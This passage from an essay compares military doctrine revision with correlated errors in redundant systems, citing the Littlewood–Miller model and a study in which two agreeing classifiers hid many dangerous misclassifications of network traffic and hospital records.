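Constant revision can destroy the common understanding that doctrine is meant to provide. Roncolato's own alternative to central control depends on that understanding. He argued that units can act without guidance and avoid firing on one another if they know their doctrine well and keep to it. Suppose an army rewrites its manual every four years and goes to war with officers who trained over the past twelve, so that three versions are in use. If equal numbers of officers learned each version, two officers chosen at random will have learned the same one only a third of the time. Neighbouring units may then interpret a short order differently, and they could be better off with a mediocre manual that everybody knows than with a good one that few people know.

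France had a mild form of this problem in 1940 because it had reservists who had trained under older manuals. If Sjøgren is right that staff officers work from memory and standing procedures, a new text also changes little until the army retrains the people who use it.

This is a good argument against rewriting everything often, but a weaker one against changing a single rule that has failed. Weygand's order worked as well as it did partly because soldiers could grasp it quickly. An army could also keep its vocabulary and change its methods. According to the Gulf War study, the 1986 manual lasted partly because it offered a way of thinking instead of a set of rules.

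### Different by design

A group can also include members who learned different things in the first place. Littlewood and Miller's 1989 extension of Eckhardt and Lee's model shows how much this could help. For each input, let θ_A be the share of all possible programs written by method A that would fail on it, and θ_B the same share for method B. The chance that one program of each kind fails on a random input is

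mean(θ_A) × mean(θ_B) + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, it is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would. This cannot happen in Eckhardt and Lee's model, where all the programs are written by a single method.

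In the example of the five officers, two who share a doctrine are both wrong in 9.8 per cent of situations. If one of them instead follows a doctrine that is just as accurate but misleads its users in a different tenth of situations, both are wrong in only 3.4 per cent, which is better than the 4 per cent expected of independent officers. If half of the misleading situations are the same for both doctrines, the figure is 6.6 per cent. If they are all the same, it is 9.8 per cent again, however different the two doctrines look.

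The formula does not show which differences matter. Buying AI models from different companies is weak evidence that the models will make different errors. A company may build its product on another's model without telling the customer, and in Bhardwaj and colleagues' missions, using a model from a different company helped no more than using a different model from the same company. A buyer could use the compression-based measure to narrow the choice, but would still have to run the models on cases with known answers and count the mistakes they share.

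### Agreement as a false all-clear

Mixed systems often accept an answer when two components agree and send the case to a person when they differ. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this on 82,332 records of computer-network traffic, which the system had to sort into four levels of danger. One component was a random forest, which takes a vote among 500 decision trees. The other looked up the five most similar past cases. This is the experiment without language models that Bhardwaj and colleagues cite.

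Each component was wrong on slightly under 20 per cent of the records, and both were wrong on 13.4 per cent. The components agreed on 57.2 per cent of the records that the whole system got wrong, so a person who looked only at disagreements would have missed those errors.

Disagreement between the components was still a useful sign of error. Judging from the study's figures, the system was wrong on about 64 per cent of the records where they differed and 14 per cent of those where they agreed. Part of that gap arose because the system was designed to choose the more serious level when the components differed, which caused many false alarms.

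The rule also affects the study's most striking result, that 90.6 per cent of the dangerous errors, those that made a threat look milder than it was, happened under agreement. The rule had already removed most of the dangerous errors that came with disagreement. A calculation from the published figures puts the share under agreement at only about 41 per cent before the rule took effect. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning sign, but it missed a large share of the dangerous errors.

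McDonnell and colleagues also argue that the alarm gets worse as components improve. With a forest about half a percentage point more accurate, the components disagreed on 13.8 per cent of records, down from 15.3 per cent. This fits the leaderboard finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, but the change is small. In a second dataset, on hospital patients with diabetes, the correlation between the components' errors rose only from 0.279 to 0.283, which could easily be chance.

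In the most useful test, McDonnell and colleagues replaced the component that looked up past cases with a support vector machine, which separates categories by drawing boundaries between them.

| | Network traffic, before | Network traffic, after | Hospital patients, before | Hospital patients, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the components' errors | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
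| Cases on which they disagreed | 13.8% | 23.1% | 45.0% | 21.4% |

The swap lowered the share of records with dangerous errors by 0.64 percentage points on the network data but raised it by 3.1 points on the hospital data, because there the new component failed on many of the same patients as the forest. An engineer who knew only that the two methods were different could not have predicted whether dangerous errors would rise or fall.

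### Costs and conditions

The network system's extra disagreement came with more false alarms. After the swap, the share of records it classified exactly right fell from 79 to 73 per cent. That trade-off is sensible if missing an attack is much worse than investigating a false alarm. Evidence supports mixing components when someone has measured the errors they share on the kind of case they will handle, and that measurement needs repeating whenever a supplier changes a model.

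Cases on which the components agree also need checking. McDonnell and colleagues had the system flag records that both components classified as normal when their combined probabilities left some doubt. This sent 6.8 per cent of all records to a person and reduced dangerous errors from 2.2 to 1.7 per cent, assuming the person got every one right. This check would miss errors made with high confidence, so a company should also inspect a random sample of the cases on which components agree.

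Organised dissent takes time and uses up goodwill. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared two formal methods, appointing a devil's advocate and debating opposing plans. The groups with a devil's advocate made better assumptions but took longer to produce their plans. A general in Lafontaine's position had little time for either method. The evidence is better for groups whose members already disagree and have time to talk, though it comes from small groups, not wartime headquarters. Armies may struggle to find such members because they select and train officers to think alike. Richard Shryock, who led the American review of the 1973 failure, thought a challenger needed to have different preconceptions from the analysts more than to know as much as they did. An officer from another service or country might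 have such preconceptions.

An army that revises its doctrine has to retrain, and for a while it loses some of its common understanding. The US Army was able to issue three manuals in ten years because no one attacked it while it was changing over. In wartime, the approach with the best evidence behind it is the one used in Burma, where the army there collected its units' lessons centrally before retraining everyone.
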